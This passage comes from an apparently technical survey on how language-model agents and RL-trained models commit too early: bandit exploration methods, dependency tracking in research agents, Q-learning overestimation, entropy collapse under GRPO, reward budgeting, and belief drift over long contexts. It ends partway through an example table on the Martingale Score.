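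With the calculator, Qwen's regret was almost the same as when UCB made the choice. The model could use the scores but not compute them reliably. The remedy is easy to apply when an agent chooses from a fixed list and sees a clear result each time.

*MACE* (Multi-Agent Contextual Exploration), also by Choi and colleagues, extends this to choices whose value depends on the situation. Before an agent consults a peer, MACE describes each candidate by a list of features $x_a$, such as how far its answer differs from the agent's own and how often it has helped before. The agent then consults the peer with the highest score:

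$$x_a^{\top}\hat\theta_a + \alpha\sqrt{x_a^{\top}A_a^{-1}x_a}.$$

The first term predicts how useful the peer will be, using weights $\hat\theta_a$ fitted to past results. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, and $\alpha$ controls its size. $A_a$ records the features of earlier consultations with that peer, so the bonus is large if the agent has rarely consulted it in similar situations. Agents did worse with $\alpha$ at 0.1 than with random choices, and values of 0.5 to 1 worked best.

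In the group with GPT-5 and three smaller models, MACE raised average accuracy on a set of hard science questions to 58%, compared with 46% for prompting and 44% for random peers. The smaller models gained most. On mathematics problems, GPT-5 finished at 88% with MACE and 89% with random peers, while Mistral-7B finished at 63% with MACE and 41% with random peers. GPT-5 scored 84% before any discussion, while the group averaged 68% after it, so a developer who wanted only the right answer could have asked GPT-5 alone. MACE is more useful when no single agent is clearly best or when each has different information.

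MACE's advantage shrinks when the peers are alike. With GPT-5, GPT-4 and two small GPT-5.4 models as peers, its regret was about the same as with prompting, though its final accuracy was higher (77% compared with 72%). MACE learned from rewards based on the correct answers, so developers need tasks with known answers to train it.

Arumugam and Griffiths handled tasks without a fixed list of options by having language models carry out *posterior sampling*, which applies Thompson sampling to tasks with many steps. One model keeps a written description of the agent's knowledge and uncertainty. A second model reads this description and proposes one specific hypothesis that fits it. A third acts as if that hypothesis were true until the attempt ends. The first model then revises the description. In the word-guessing game Wordle, the hypothesis is a possible target word.

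The agent still commits to a hypothesis, but only for one attempt, and then it draws a new one. The method depends on how well the models do each job. In a task where actions had partly random results, regret kept growing at a steady rate with GPT-4o, while with o1-mini it was about as low as for the standard algorithm. Even then, performance worsened as the number of situations and actions grew, because the models planned badly when results were random. The agent also needs repeated attempts at the same task, which a one-off research question doesn't provide.

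### Keeping early conclusions reversible

For one-off research, the agent can instead commit but keep track of what depends on each commitment. In the shop example, the choice of which prices to look up and the draft report both depend on the guess about prices. If the agent later finds the checkout fault, it should drop both but keep the sales figures it collected.

Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPREWIND*, built a system that does this for agents that search the web and write reports. It records sources, claims, plans and drafts as a graph, with links showing which rest on which. Before the agent accepts a conclusion, a language model estimates how far it would narrow the remaining explanations, how much conflicting information it would push aside and how much work it would take to undo. The average of these is the conclusion's irreversibility. The same model estimates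 how well later steps would expose a mistake, and the system can block the conclusion if

$$\text{irreversibility} \times (1 - \text{chance of exposing a mistake})$$

is above a threshold such as 0.35. Suppose irreversibility is 0.7. If later steps have a 60% chance of exposing a mistake, the product is 0.28 and the agent may go ahead. At 30% it is 0.49, so the agent must look for more evidence or keep other explanations open. If strong contrary evidence turns up after the agent has accepted a conclusion, the system withdraws it along with whatever depended on it alone.

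With GPT-4o as the agent, the share of accepted conclusions that later evidence overturned fell from 31.7% to 13.1%. When the agent started from the least plausible of five competing beliefs, it fell from 46.4% to 20.2%. An agent could also lower this share by never looking for contrary evidence, but the reports improved too. Across four models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro, they included 3.6 percentage points more of the expected findings, and a slightly larger share of what they reported was correct. They still missed most of the expected findings. GPT-5.4, the best of the four, found 40% on one benchmark, compared with 37% without the system.

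The system also helped when Abaskohi and colleagues planted misleading evidence at the start. With one kind of misleading evidence, the ordinary agent avoided adopting the unsupported position in 38% of runs and the agent with DeepRewind in 76%. DeepRewind added only 14% to the running time and about 5% to the text the models had to process. However, Abaskohi and colleagues tried a few settings and reported the best, which may overstate the benefit. They also didn't check whether the model's estimates of irreversibility were accurate. If the graph misses a link, the system will leave part of a mistaken conclusion in place.

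### Testing an agent for early commitment

An auditor can test for early commitment in an afternoon or two, starting with a simulation and then moving to the agent's real work.

1. Set up a bandit problem with known rewards and neutral names, such as five options that succeed 60% or 40% of the time. Run UCB and a greedy agent on it first, and lengthen the runs until UCB clearly does better.
2. Run the agent at least 40 times and count suffix failures in the second half of each run. No failures in 40 runs makes a true rate above about 7% unlikely. Also check that the agent doesn't choose every option equally often to the end.
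3. Repeat the test with a discouraging name on the best option, and again with all rewards shifted below zero. If the results change much, the agent's behaviour with neutral names is a poor guide to what it will do in practice.
4. Take real tasks with known answers and plant a plausible but wrong lead near the start, with evidence against it later on. Count how often the agent drops the lead after reading that evidence, and compare its final accuracy with its accuracy on the same tasks without the lead.
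5. If the agent stays with a bad option, give it a list of untried alternatives. If that doesn't help, give it calculated scores for them. An agent that improves with the list was short of ideas, and one that improves only with the scores was weighing the evidence badly.

In the fourth step, the auditor should check the agent's log to confirm that it opened the contrary evidence, because the remedy depends on whether it did. Dependency tracking can help an agent that read the evidence and carried on, but an agent whose searches never reached it needs a rule or a person to send it looking elsewhere.

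## Reinforcement learning that inflates values or stops improving too soon

Reinforcement learning can teach an agent to commit too early. It can lead the agent to greatly overestimate the value of some actions. It can also make the agent so consistent that it stops trying the alternatives it would need to improve.

### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Suppose an agent can take ten actions, all worth 0, and has estimated the value of each with a standard error of 1. If the agent picks the action with the highest estimate, it will tend to pick one with a large positive error, and on average it will expect about 1.5 from an action worth 0. This *maximization bias* arises even when every estimate is right on average, and it grows with the number of actions, from 0.56 for two to 2.5 for a hundred.

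Developers can make the same mistake. If a team trains ten equally good versions of a model, and each test score has a standard error of 2 points, the best score will be about 3 points too high on average. Testing the winner again on new questions gives an unbiased score.

### How Q-learning feeds the error back

*Q-learning*, which dates from 1989, estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and acting well afterwards. When the agent takes an action, receives a reward $r$ and arrives in a new situation $s'$, it makes the update

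$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right].$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The estimate moves toward the target $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, which is too high on average because it contains the highest of several noisy estimates. The inflated estimate then becomes part of the target for the previous situation.

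The errors can build up quickly. Suppose every situation offers ten worthless actions that all lead to the same next situation, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent overstates the value of the last situation by about 1.54 and the one before it by $0.9 \times 1.54 + 1.54 \approx 2.9$. Far from the end, the overstatement approaches $1.54/(1-0.9)$, or about 15.

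If the agent keeps a separate estimate for every situation and action, more data shrink the errors, and Q-learning converges to the right values under standard conditions. Large problems require a neural network, whose errors may not shrink with more data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) proved that errors from any source can push values above the truth, even when the estimates are right on average. Choosing the action with the highest estimate also passes on overestimates more readily than underestimates, an observation that *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) traces to work by Thrun and Schwartz in 1993.

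Inflation does no harm if it is the same for every option. But suppose an agent can enter a room with one action, which it knows is worth 1, or a room with ten actions, each of which is worth 0 and has been tried once. The second room looks worth about 1.5, so the agent goes there. If it can keep experimenting, it soon corrects the mistake. After three tries of each action, the second room looks worth about 0.9, and the agent goes back to the first.

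### Learning from a fixed dataset

An agent that learns only from existing records, such as a hospital's past treatments, can't correct an overestimate of an action's value by trying the action. Records also tend to cover actions unevenly, so some estimates are much noisier than others.

Suppose the records contain 900 results for action A, which is worth 0.5, and one result for each of nine other actions, which are worth 0. If single results have a standard deviation of 1, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the nine looks better than A. The agent then chooses a worse action and estimates its value at about 1.5, and training longer on the same records doesn't help.

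Pessimism helps here, although it made exploring agents more likely to get stuck. If the agent scores each action by its estimate minus two standard errors, the chance that it rejects A falls from 96% to about 7%. But it will also pass over a good action that has few records. That is usually a reasonable trade-off if nobody can test the action, and a poor one if a small trial is possible.

### Separate estimates for choosing and evaluating

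*Double Q-learning*, which Hado van Hasselt proposed in 2010, keeps two sets of estimates. One chooses the best-looking action in the next situation and the other evaluates it. *Suppressing Overestimation in Q-Learning through Adversarial Behaviors* (2023) sets out the rule. For an update to the first set, the target is

$$r + \gamma\, Q_2\!\left(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q_1(s',a')\right).$$

At each step, the agent picks at random which set to update and swaps their roles accordingly. If ten actions are all worth 0 and the two sets' errors are independent, the action that looks best in the first set has an average estimate of 0 in the second, so the bias disappears.

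When the actions differ in value, this method gives estimates that are too low. Suppose one action is worth 1 and nine are worth 0, again with standard errors of 1. The highest single estimate averages 1.75. The double estimate averages 0.34, because the best action has the highest estimate in the first set only 34% of the time. Both averages get closer to 1 as the noise shrinks.

*Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) describes a way to tune the bias by changing how many estimates the agent keeps of each action's value. The agent chooses the action whose lowest estimate is highest. For ten actions whose true value is zero, two independent estimates of each reduce the bias from 1.5 to about 0.7, and four reduce it to about zero. More than four would make it negative. TD3, a 2018 algorithm, also takes the lower of two estimates.

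Most of these results are old, but the remedies are still in use. By 2021, the double estimator had become a default part of Q-learning with neural networks, according to *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning*. The usual version, Double DQN, chooses actions with the current network and evaluates them with an older copy. The two networks share many errors, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the correction for overestimation as only partial.

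Developers now often train reasoning language models with methods that don't learn a value function, so the training targets don't include a maximum over noisy estimates. Models trained this way can still stop improving too soon, but for a different reason.

### How right-or-wrong rewards narrow a model's choices

A common method of this kind is *GRPO* (group relative policy optimization). The model writes several answers to each problem, and a program marks each one right or wrong. An answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative ones less likely.

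Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, analysed a simple case in which each option has a score $z$ and a probability proportional to $e^{z}$. The basic form of this training changes an option's score by

$$\text{learning rate} \times \text{probability} \times \text{advantage}.$$

Common options therefore gain more than equally good rare ones. Suppose a model tries to solve a problem using approach X 60% of the time, approach Y 10% of the time, and a wrong approach the other 30%. X and Y always give the right answer. The table shows the average effect of one update with a learning rate of 1, without dividing by the standard deviation.

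| Approach | Probability | Advantage | Change in score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (right) | 60% | +0.3 | +0.18 | 67.5% |
| Y (right) | 10% | +0.3 | +0.03 | 9.7% |
| Wrong | 30% | −0.7 | −0.21 | 22.8% |

Y becomes less likely even though it is always right. After four updates, X is at 80% and Y at 8%.

Even if Y would work better than X on harder problems, the model may not learn to use it, because training can't reinforce an approach that the model doesn't sample. With eight answers per problem, an approach with a probability of 10% appears at least once in 57% of groups. At 1% it appears in 8% of groups, and at 0.1% in fewer than 1%. This loss of exploration is a gradual form of the lock-in that affects greedy agents.

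### Policy entropy

*Policy entropy* measures how spread out an agent's choices are. If option $i$ has probability $p_i$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

A model that gives four possible next words 25% each has an entropy of 1.39. The entropy falls to 0.17 if the model gives one word 97% and the others 1% each, and to 0 if it always picks the same word. Raising $e$ to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of options, which is 4, 1.2 and 1 in these cases. For a whole answer, researchers average the entropy over all the positions in the text.

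In the example above, one update lowers the entropy from 0.90 to 0.83. Cui and colleagues give a formula for the change:

$$\Delta H \approx -\,\text{learning rate} \times \text{Cov}\left(\ln p,\; p \times \text{advantage}\right).$$

The covariance is positive when likely options tend to have high advantages. Reinforcing an option that the model already favours lowers entropy, while reinforcing a rare one raises it. In the example, the formula predicts a fall of 0.06, close to the actual 0.07. When Cui and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, the covariance stayed positive throughout and closely tracked the fall in entropy.

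They also trained 11 open-weight models on mathematics and coding. In runs of 2,400 steps, the models lost 73% of their entropy on average, and made 76% of their gains, in the first 200 steps. Across the runs, performance $R$ closely followed

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the training data. Performance therefore rises in a straight line as the effective number of options falls, and it reaches a ceiling of $b - a$ when the entropy is zero. For example, if a run scores 30% at an entropy of 0.6 and 40% at 0.3, the formula puts its ceiling at about 47%. Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 steps of some runs and predicted the scores 200 steps later, with typical errors of 0.5 points in mathematics and 1.9 in coding.

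The fit is useful for forecasting, but it doesn't show that losing entropy causes the gains or the plateau. In these runs, scores rose and entropy fell quickly, then both levelled off. Two quantities that change together will often fit a smooth curve, whatever the connection between them. Cui and colleagues used no entropy bonus or similar control in these runs, and they say the relation may not be universal.

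Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, found that a model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, kept rising when they held its entropy near its starting level. Across benchmarks, the correlation between entropy and average accuracy ranged from −0.89 for coding to 0.63 for following instructions.

### Keeping entropy from collapsing

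Many researchers see the rapid fall in entropy, or *entropy collapse*, as the problem to prevent. He, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue for this view in detail in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, based on training a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model.

They found that reusing data speeds up the collapse in entropy. With one update from each batch of answers, entropy fell gradually and test scores kept rising, but with two or four, entropy soon fell close to zero and scores stalled. The extra updates are tempting because they add little time. Generating the answers takes about three quarters of the training time, and a thousand steps took 116 hours with one update per batch and 118 with four.

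The most direct remedy is an *entropy bonus*, which adds a multiple of the entropy to the quantity that training maximizes. He and colleagues found the multiple hard to set. Entropy still collapsed with a multiple of 0.0001, but with 0.0005 or more it eventually shot up and the model broke down. In another test, a multiple of 0.001 let entropy fall on one set of mathematics problems and made it rise on another.

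They therefore adjusted the multiple during training. When entropy was below a target of 0.2, they raised the multiple by 0.005 at each step. When entropy was above the target, they lowered the multiple and switched off the bonus. This prevented collapse and improved test scores even with four updates per batch, although entropy was unstable in that case. Jin and colleagues used the same method, and their model overtook one trained without it. These results are the best evidence for the preventive view, because only the bonus changed.

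Another remedy is to raise the upper limit at which updates are *clipped*. With the usual setting of 0.2, training gives no credit for raising a token's probability beyond 1.2 times its value when the model wrote the batch. A token at 1% can therefore gain credit only up to 1.2%, while one at 90% can gain it up to 100%. A higher limit gives rare tokens more room to rise, but the right value varies. In experiments by He and colleagues, 0.25 and 0.265 gave better results, but at 0.28 entropy rose sharply and scores didn't improve.

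Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, also tried 0.28, on a different model. This setting prevented collapse, but entropy jumped early in training and performance levelled off after about 100 steps. High entropy doesn't guarantee useful variety. As entropy rose, the model's choices at uncertain points became more formulaic, with words such as "so" and "let" replacing "wait" and "perhaps".

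Cui and colleagues instead restrain the tokens that contribute most to the covariance. Their *Clip-Cov* method blocks updates for a small random selection of these tokens, and *KL-Cov* penalizes changes to those with the highest covariance. *Recipe*, a page in the documentation of the verl training library, reports average benchmark scores for a 32-billion-parameter model of 45.8% with GRPO, 47.2% with a higher clipping limit, 50.3% with Clip-Cov and 52.2% with KL-Cov. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it reports an average gain over GRPO of only 2 points.

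*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found that models tend to be uncertain at turning points in their reasoning, such as the word "however", and when they check their own work. Its method adds a limited amount to the advantage of uncertain tokens. This encourages longer reasoning and is gentler than directly pushing the model to be more random.

### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

Developers regularly save a copy of the model, called a *checkpoint*. If entropy has already collapsed, they can return to a checkpoint from before the collapse and train differently from there. *Long-MDR* (Tai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with an agent that researches questions by searching the web and examining images, using tools for up to 75 turns.

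Small changes in entropy matter more on long tasks. If an agent takes its favourite option on 97% of turns, 90% of its 75-turn runs will include at least one other choice. If it takes its favourite on 99.9% of turns, only 7% of runs will.

Tai and colleagues don't treat every fall in entropy as a problem, because entropy should fall as an agent becomes good at a task. Their system compares moving averages from now and from $w$ updates ago, and intervenes if several checks in a row meet both conditions:

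$$H_{\text{then}} - H_{\text{now}} \ge \delta_H \quad\text{and}\quad |\text{score}_{\text{now}} - \text{score}_{\text{then}}| \le \delta_a.$$

For example, with thresholds of 0.2 and 0.02, it would act if entropy fell from 0.40 to 0.15 while the average score rose only from 0.52 to 0.53.

The system then restores the model and the state of the optimizer (the program that computes the updates). It raises the entropy bonus to 0.005 and lowers the learning rate from $2 \times 10^{-6}$ to $1.5 \times 10^{-6}$. In the run that Tai and colleagues report, the system went back to step 20. Five steps later, entropy had recovered and validation performance was higher than in the original continuation.

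This is weak evidence that the bonus helped, because the learning rate changed at the same time and there was only one run. The system also intervenes only when a run is going badly, so a rerun with the same settings might have looked better by chance. Several reruns from step 20 with the old settings would be a good comparison. Even so, the method takes little time to try. The agent took about 25 minutes per step to generate its attempts, so discarding five steps wasted about two hours.

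### Treating low entropy as a symptom

Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, challenged the preventive view. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, for 500 steps in three separate runs, using ordinary GRPO, GRPO with an entropy bonus in the training objective, and GRPO with an entropy bonus in the rewards. All three runs then continued with ordinary GRPO for another 500 steps. Both bonuses raised entropy while in use, but neither led to a higher plateau afterwards.

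If early variety had helped the model find better approaches, some of the benefit should have lasted. The result therefore counts against using a temporary bonus early in training. It is less relevant to the method of He and colleagues, which keeps entropy up throughout. Jia and colleagues also accept that entropy may play a causal role in other settings.

They also found that Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, which build on a method called DAPO, did not consistently improve on it. With Qwen3-8B, DAPO averaged 61.9% across five benchmarks, Clip-Cov 58.0% and KL-Cov 61.1%. With a smaller Llama model, KL-Cov did slightly better than DAPO and Clip-Cov slightly worse.

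Jia and colleagues argue that a better explanation for early plateaus is how strongly training favours right answers over wrong ones. Suppose training penalizes departures from the starting model with strength $\beta$, and right and wrong answers earn $r^{+}$ and $r^{-}$. The ideal policy then multiplies the starting odds of a right answer over a wrong one by $e^{\kappa}$, where

$$\kappa = \frac{r^{+} - r^{-}}{\beta}$$

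is the *sharpness*. They compared three settings.

| Reward gap | $\beta$ | Sharpness $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.001 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 200 |

Higher sharpness made accuracy level off much earlier, but lower sharpness slowed learning and reduced final accuracy, so lowering it everywhere is not a good fix. Even $e^{200}$ is enormous, so training pushes toward near certainty in all three settings, and the main difference is how hard it pushes.

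### Sharing a fixed reward among right answers

*Reward budgeting* reduces the pressure only on problems that the model already solves often. The correct answers to each problem split a total reward of 1 equally. If $k$ of the $G$ answers in a group are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of $1/k - 1/G$ and each wrong one has $-1/G$. Groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong produce no update.

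In a group of eight, if only one answer is right, it gets the whole reward and has an advantage of $1 - 0.125 = 0.875$. If six are right, each gets one sixth of the reward and has an advantage of $0.167 - 0.125 = 0.042$. Wrong answers have an advantage of $-0.125$ in both cases. The table compares this with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The sharpness figures assume $\beta = 0.001$.

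| Method | Right answers | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1 of 8 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 3,024 |
| GRPO | 6 of 8 | 0.58 | −1.73 | 2,309 |
| Dr. GRPO | 1 of 8 | 0.88 | −0.13 | 1,000 |
| Dr. GRPO | 6 of 8 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 1,000 |
| Reward budgeting | 1 of 8 | 0.88 | −0.13 | 1,000 |
| Reward budgeting | 6 of 8 | 0.04 | −0.13 | 167 |

As the number of right answers the model gives to a problem rises from one to six, sharpness falls by 24% under GRPO and by 83% under reward budgeting. At seven right answers, sharpness under GRPO returns to 3,024, its value at one, so GRPO pushes the model as hard on a problem it has nearly mastered as on one it has barely begun to solve.

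Jia and colleagues prove what this method maximizes on average, leaving aside clipping. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, the value of a small increase in $p$ is

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^{G-1}}{p}.$$

With eight answers, this weight is 4.9 when $p$ is one eighth and 1.3 when $p$ is three quarters, so the same improvement counts nearly four times as much on the harder problem. Under the usual goal of maximizing average reward, it would count the same on both.

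Adding reward budgeting to six training methods on each of two models raised average scores in all 12 comparisons, by 3.2 to 6.7 points for Qwen3-8B and by 2.9 to 5.8 for the Llama model. GRPO on Qwen3-8B gained most when training included a penalty for departing from the starting model, with its average rising from 59.9% to 66.5%. Without the penalty, reward budgeting added 5.4 points. On individual benchmarks, gains reached 12.5 points on one competition set and 10 on the AIME.

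The individual gains are less certain than they look, because each AIME set has only 30 problems, so 10 points is three problems, and each setting had only one training run. Jia and colleagues describe the Qwen scores as averages over eight answers per problem, but all of the AIME scores correspond to whole numbers of problems. Averages over eight answers would rarely do that, so these scores may be based on fewer answers than reported. The rise in all 12 averages is better evidence than any single score.

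Entropy was mostly lower with reward budgeting than without it, even though accuracy was higher. This is the strongest evidence that a model doesn't need high entropy to get past an early plateau.

Wu and colleagues also change the advantages according to how often the model succeeds. One version of their method reinforces the right answers and ignores the wrong ones when up to 60% of a group's answers are right. Above 60%, it penalizes the wrong answers and ignores the right ones. This improved accuracy and kept entropy steady.

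The two sides of the dispute may be closer than they seem, since Clip-Cov, KL-Cov and reward budgeting all weaken updates that make common successes even more common. The results suggest that developers should watch entropy but first look for the updates that lower it too fast. They could start by using each batch only once and sharing rewards as Jia and colleagues do. If the model still plateaus early, an adjustable entropy bonus is worth testing. Most of this evidence comes from fairly small models on questions with checkable answers, so larger models or less clear-cut tasks may behave differently.

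### Healthy and premature convergence in a training log

Entropy falls in both healthy and premature convergence. To tell them apart, a developer also needs the model's accuracy on held-out problems and the share of groups that contain both right and wrong answers, because under GRPO the model learns only from these mixed groups.

| Entropy | Accuracy on held-out problems | Mixed groups | Likely explanation | What to try |
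|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | Rising | Many | Healthy learning | Continue |
| Falling sharply | Flat | Many | Premature convergence | Return to an earlier checkpoint and change the updates |
| Low | Flat | Few, most groups all right | The model has mastered the training problems | Harder problems |
| Any | Flat | Few, most groups all wrong | The problems are too hard | Easier problems or worked examples |
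| Rising sharply | Flat or falling | Any | Too much randomness | A smaller entropy bonus or lower clipping limit |

The case in the fourth row is easy to mistake for premature convergence. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, 85% of groups of eight attempts contain no right answer. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a guide based on failed training runs, advises developers with a flat solve rate to check first whether the task is within the model's reach.

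Another useful check is to compare how often the model is right on one try with how often it is right at least once in many tries. If the first rises while the second falls, the model is losing alternatives. Jin and colleagues saw a version of this when they made more updates from each batch. Rewards on the training problems rose and average test accuracy improved by less than a point, but the share of test problems that the model solved at least once in 64 tries fell.

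Developers need a consistent definition of a plateau. Jia and colleagues fit a smooth curve to the validation scores and mark the start of the plateau at the first point that meets two conditions. The curve must change by no more than 2% of its total range over the next tenth of the run, and no later point may be higher by more than 10% of that range. Both conditions must hold for a further 6% of the run. In a 1,000-step run where accuracy rises from 30% to 60%, this means a change of at most 0.6 points over 100 steps and at most 3 points still to gain. This rule works only after the run has ended, because it uses later scores, while the rule that Tai and colleagues use can raise an alarm during training.

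Developers should apply these checks to individual runs, since averaging many runs can make a weak link between entropy and accuracy look strong. The log can show signs of premature convergence, but to confirm it, a developer has to resume from an earlier checkpoint with different settings and see whether the model reaches a higher score at an acceptable cost. If several reasonable changes all lead to the same plateau, the model has probably learned what it can from those problems.

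### Overconfidence after entropy collapse

Entropy collapse also tends to occur with poor calibration. Jin and colleagues compared the probabilities that a mathematics model assigned to the words of its right and wrong answers. Before GRPO training, right answers had higher probabilities. Training raised both and narrowed the gap, so probability became a worse guide to whether an answer was right.

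They then varied the coefficient on the entropy bonus. A coefficient of −0.001, which rewards low entropy, made the overconfidence worse. A coefficient of 0.001 reduced it, and 0.002 reduced it further.

Some of this follows from the definition of entropy, since a model with very low entropy gives a high probability to nearly everything it writes, including its mistakes. The narrowing gap is more important because rescaling the probabilities can't correct it. An entropy bonus eased the problem in this experiment, but it rewards uncertainty about right and wrong answers alike. The calibration rewards described earlier penalize unwarranted confidence directly, but only the confidence a model states. A developer who uses word probabilities to decide when an agent should check its work therefore needs to measure those probabilities again after each round of reinforcement learning.

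## How a language model's beliefs shift during long sessions

Reinforcement learning changes a model's confidence by changing its weights. The weights stay fixed during a session, but the model's answers can still change because each one depends on the *context*, which consists of the instructions, the conversation, the documents the model has read and its own earlier output. An agent that works for hours builds up a long context, and some of it can shift beliefs that nobody meant to change.

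### Telling drift from revision

Suppose an agent gives a supplier a 0.70 chance of delivering on time, and two hours later gives it 0.45. The change may be proper belief revision if the agent has found three reports of late deliveries in the meantime, but it is belief drift if the agent has only read a user's repeated grumbling. The two numbers are the same in both cases, so an auditor needs an experiment to tell revision from drift.

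One design replaces the session with irrelevant text of the same length, such as a gardening manual. The manual's text is equally probable whether or not the supplier is reliable, so it shouldn't change the model's belief about the supplier. Another design gives the model balanced evidence, which should leave its belief roughly unchanged, but it is hard to be sure that two arguments are equally strong.

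Presenting the same evidence in two orders can reveal an unjustified shift in a model's beliefs, even if we don't know how strong the evidence is. Under Bayes' rule, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, and the product is the same in any order. If a model gives a claim a probability of 0.40 after reading the case for it and then the case against it, but 0.60 after reading them in the reverse order, the order caused the 0.20 gap. The test doesn't work when the order itself carries information, as when one report corrects an earlier one.

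An auditor can also test for drift without giving the model any new evidence. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly with its earlier answers in its context. Those answers contained no new information about the question, but the model's average probabilities still shifted over roughly the first five answers before settling.

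The beliefs the model settled on were less accurate than the ones it started with. On a set of commonsense questions, they were right 50% of the time, compared with 78% when the model answered once in the usual way. Starting the series of answers with five that the model had given independently removed much of the drift and restored accuracy to 78%.

### Debate, persuasion, reading and research

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, studied larger models in more realistic sessions. They asked a model a question, gave it a task that filled its context, and then asked the same question again.

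In two of the tasks, a second model tried to change the first model's views, either in a debate or through ten rounds of persuasion. The topics were 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that one model would help with and the other would refuse. The other two tasks involved no persuasion. The model read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, or researched those figures on the web, and then answered 51 political survey questions.

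Geng and colleagues measured belief by asking the model which of two positions it supported and by giving it a task in which its choice of action or tool implied a position. For example, a model that says it supports veganism might or might not choose a vegan restaurant. The table gives the percentage of stated positions that changed, followed by the percentage of actions that changed. The persuasion figures are for arguments based on facts.

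| | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
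| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |

GPT-5 changed more than half of its stated positions after debate. Facts persuaded it most often, as they should a reasonable agent, but telling it that high-status people held a view persuaded it nearly as often (64.4%). Research had less effect than reading, probably because the research agent kept short excerpts and summaries, while the reading task supplied whole texts.

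Stated positions and actions often changed by different amounts. After research, GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its stated positions but 9.9% of its actions, so an auditor who only asked for its positions would have missed most of the change. Some of this gap may be noise, because a second model had to judge which position each action implied. The choice of persuasion technique made no significant difference to actions, which is consistent with noise. But actions changed more as the conversations got longer, which noise alone wouldn't explain.

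### How much of the change is unjustified?

Moral and political questions have no answer key, so nobody can check whether the new positions were better. But researchers can measure how often a model would have changed its answers anyway. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) included a control for this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small model, which of two latitudes was correct for a given city, then asked again without showing it its first answer or any new information. Their averages imply that it changed about 12% of its answers.

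The models and questions differ, but a baseline anywhere near 12% would account for most of the smaller figures in the table. The direction of the changes also suggests that many of them are random. GPT-5's answers moved a net 7.2 points toward conservative positions after it read conservative texts, and a net 1.4 points toward progressive positions after it read progressive ones. That averages 4.3 points toward the text, but 13.5% of answers changed, so about 9% must have moved toward the text and 4.6% away from it. Persuasion doesn't explain the changes away from the text, and random variation would produce about as many toward it. Only around a third of the changes look like an effect of what the text argued.

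The larger changes are harder to attribute to noise, and a further test by Geng and colleagues suggests that some weren't responses to relevant evidence. For each question, they masked the 200 sentences in each text that were closest to it in meaning. After reading the masked conservative texts, Grok 4 still changed its position in 27 of 30 cases. Geng and colleagues conclude that a text's general framing matters more than its content on the topic.

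The results don't support so strong a conclusion. The 200 relevant sentences alone also changed Grok 4's position in 27 of 30 cases, so either part of the text was enough to change it. With progressive texts, positions changed 53% of the time when 200 sentences were masked and 73% when only ten were. The measure of closeness could also have missed relevant passages in a long book. Still, a developer should suspect drift if a model changes its view on gun control after reading a book without its passages on gun control.

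### Predictable changes and the Martingale Score

Another approach looks for a pattern across many changes and doesn't require anyone to judge the evidence. Let $b_0$ be a belief before some reasoning and $b_1$ the belief afterwards. An agent that follows Bayes' rule satisfies the *martingale property*,

$$E[\,b_1 - b_0 \mid b_0\,] = 0,$$

which means, as explained earlier, that nobody can predict the direction of its next change from its current belief.

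The *Martingale Score* of He and colleagues is the slope of a line that predicts the change $\Delta_i = b_{1,i} - b_{0,i}$ from the starting belief:

$$M = \frac{\sum_i (\Delta_i - \bar\Delta)(b_{0,i} - \bar b_0)}{\sum_i (b_{0,i} - \bar b_0)^2}.$$

Suppose an agent reasons about five questions.

| Question | Belief before | Belief after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.32 | +0.02 |
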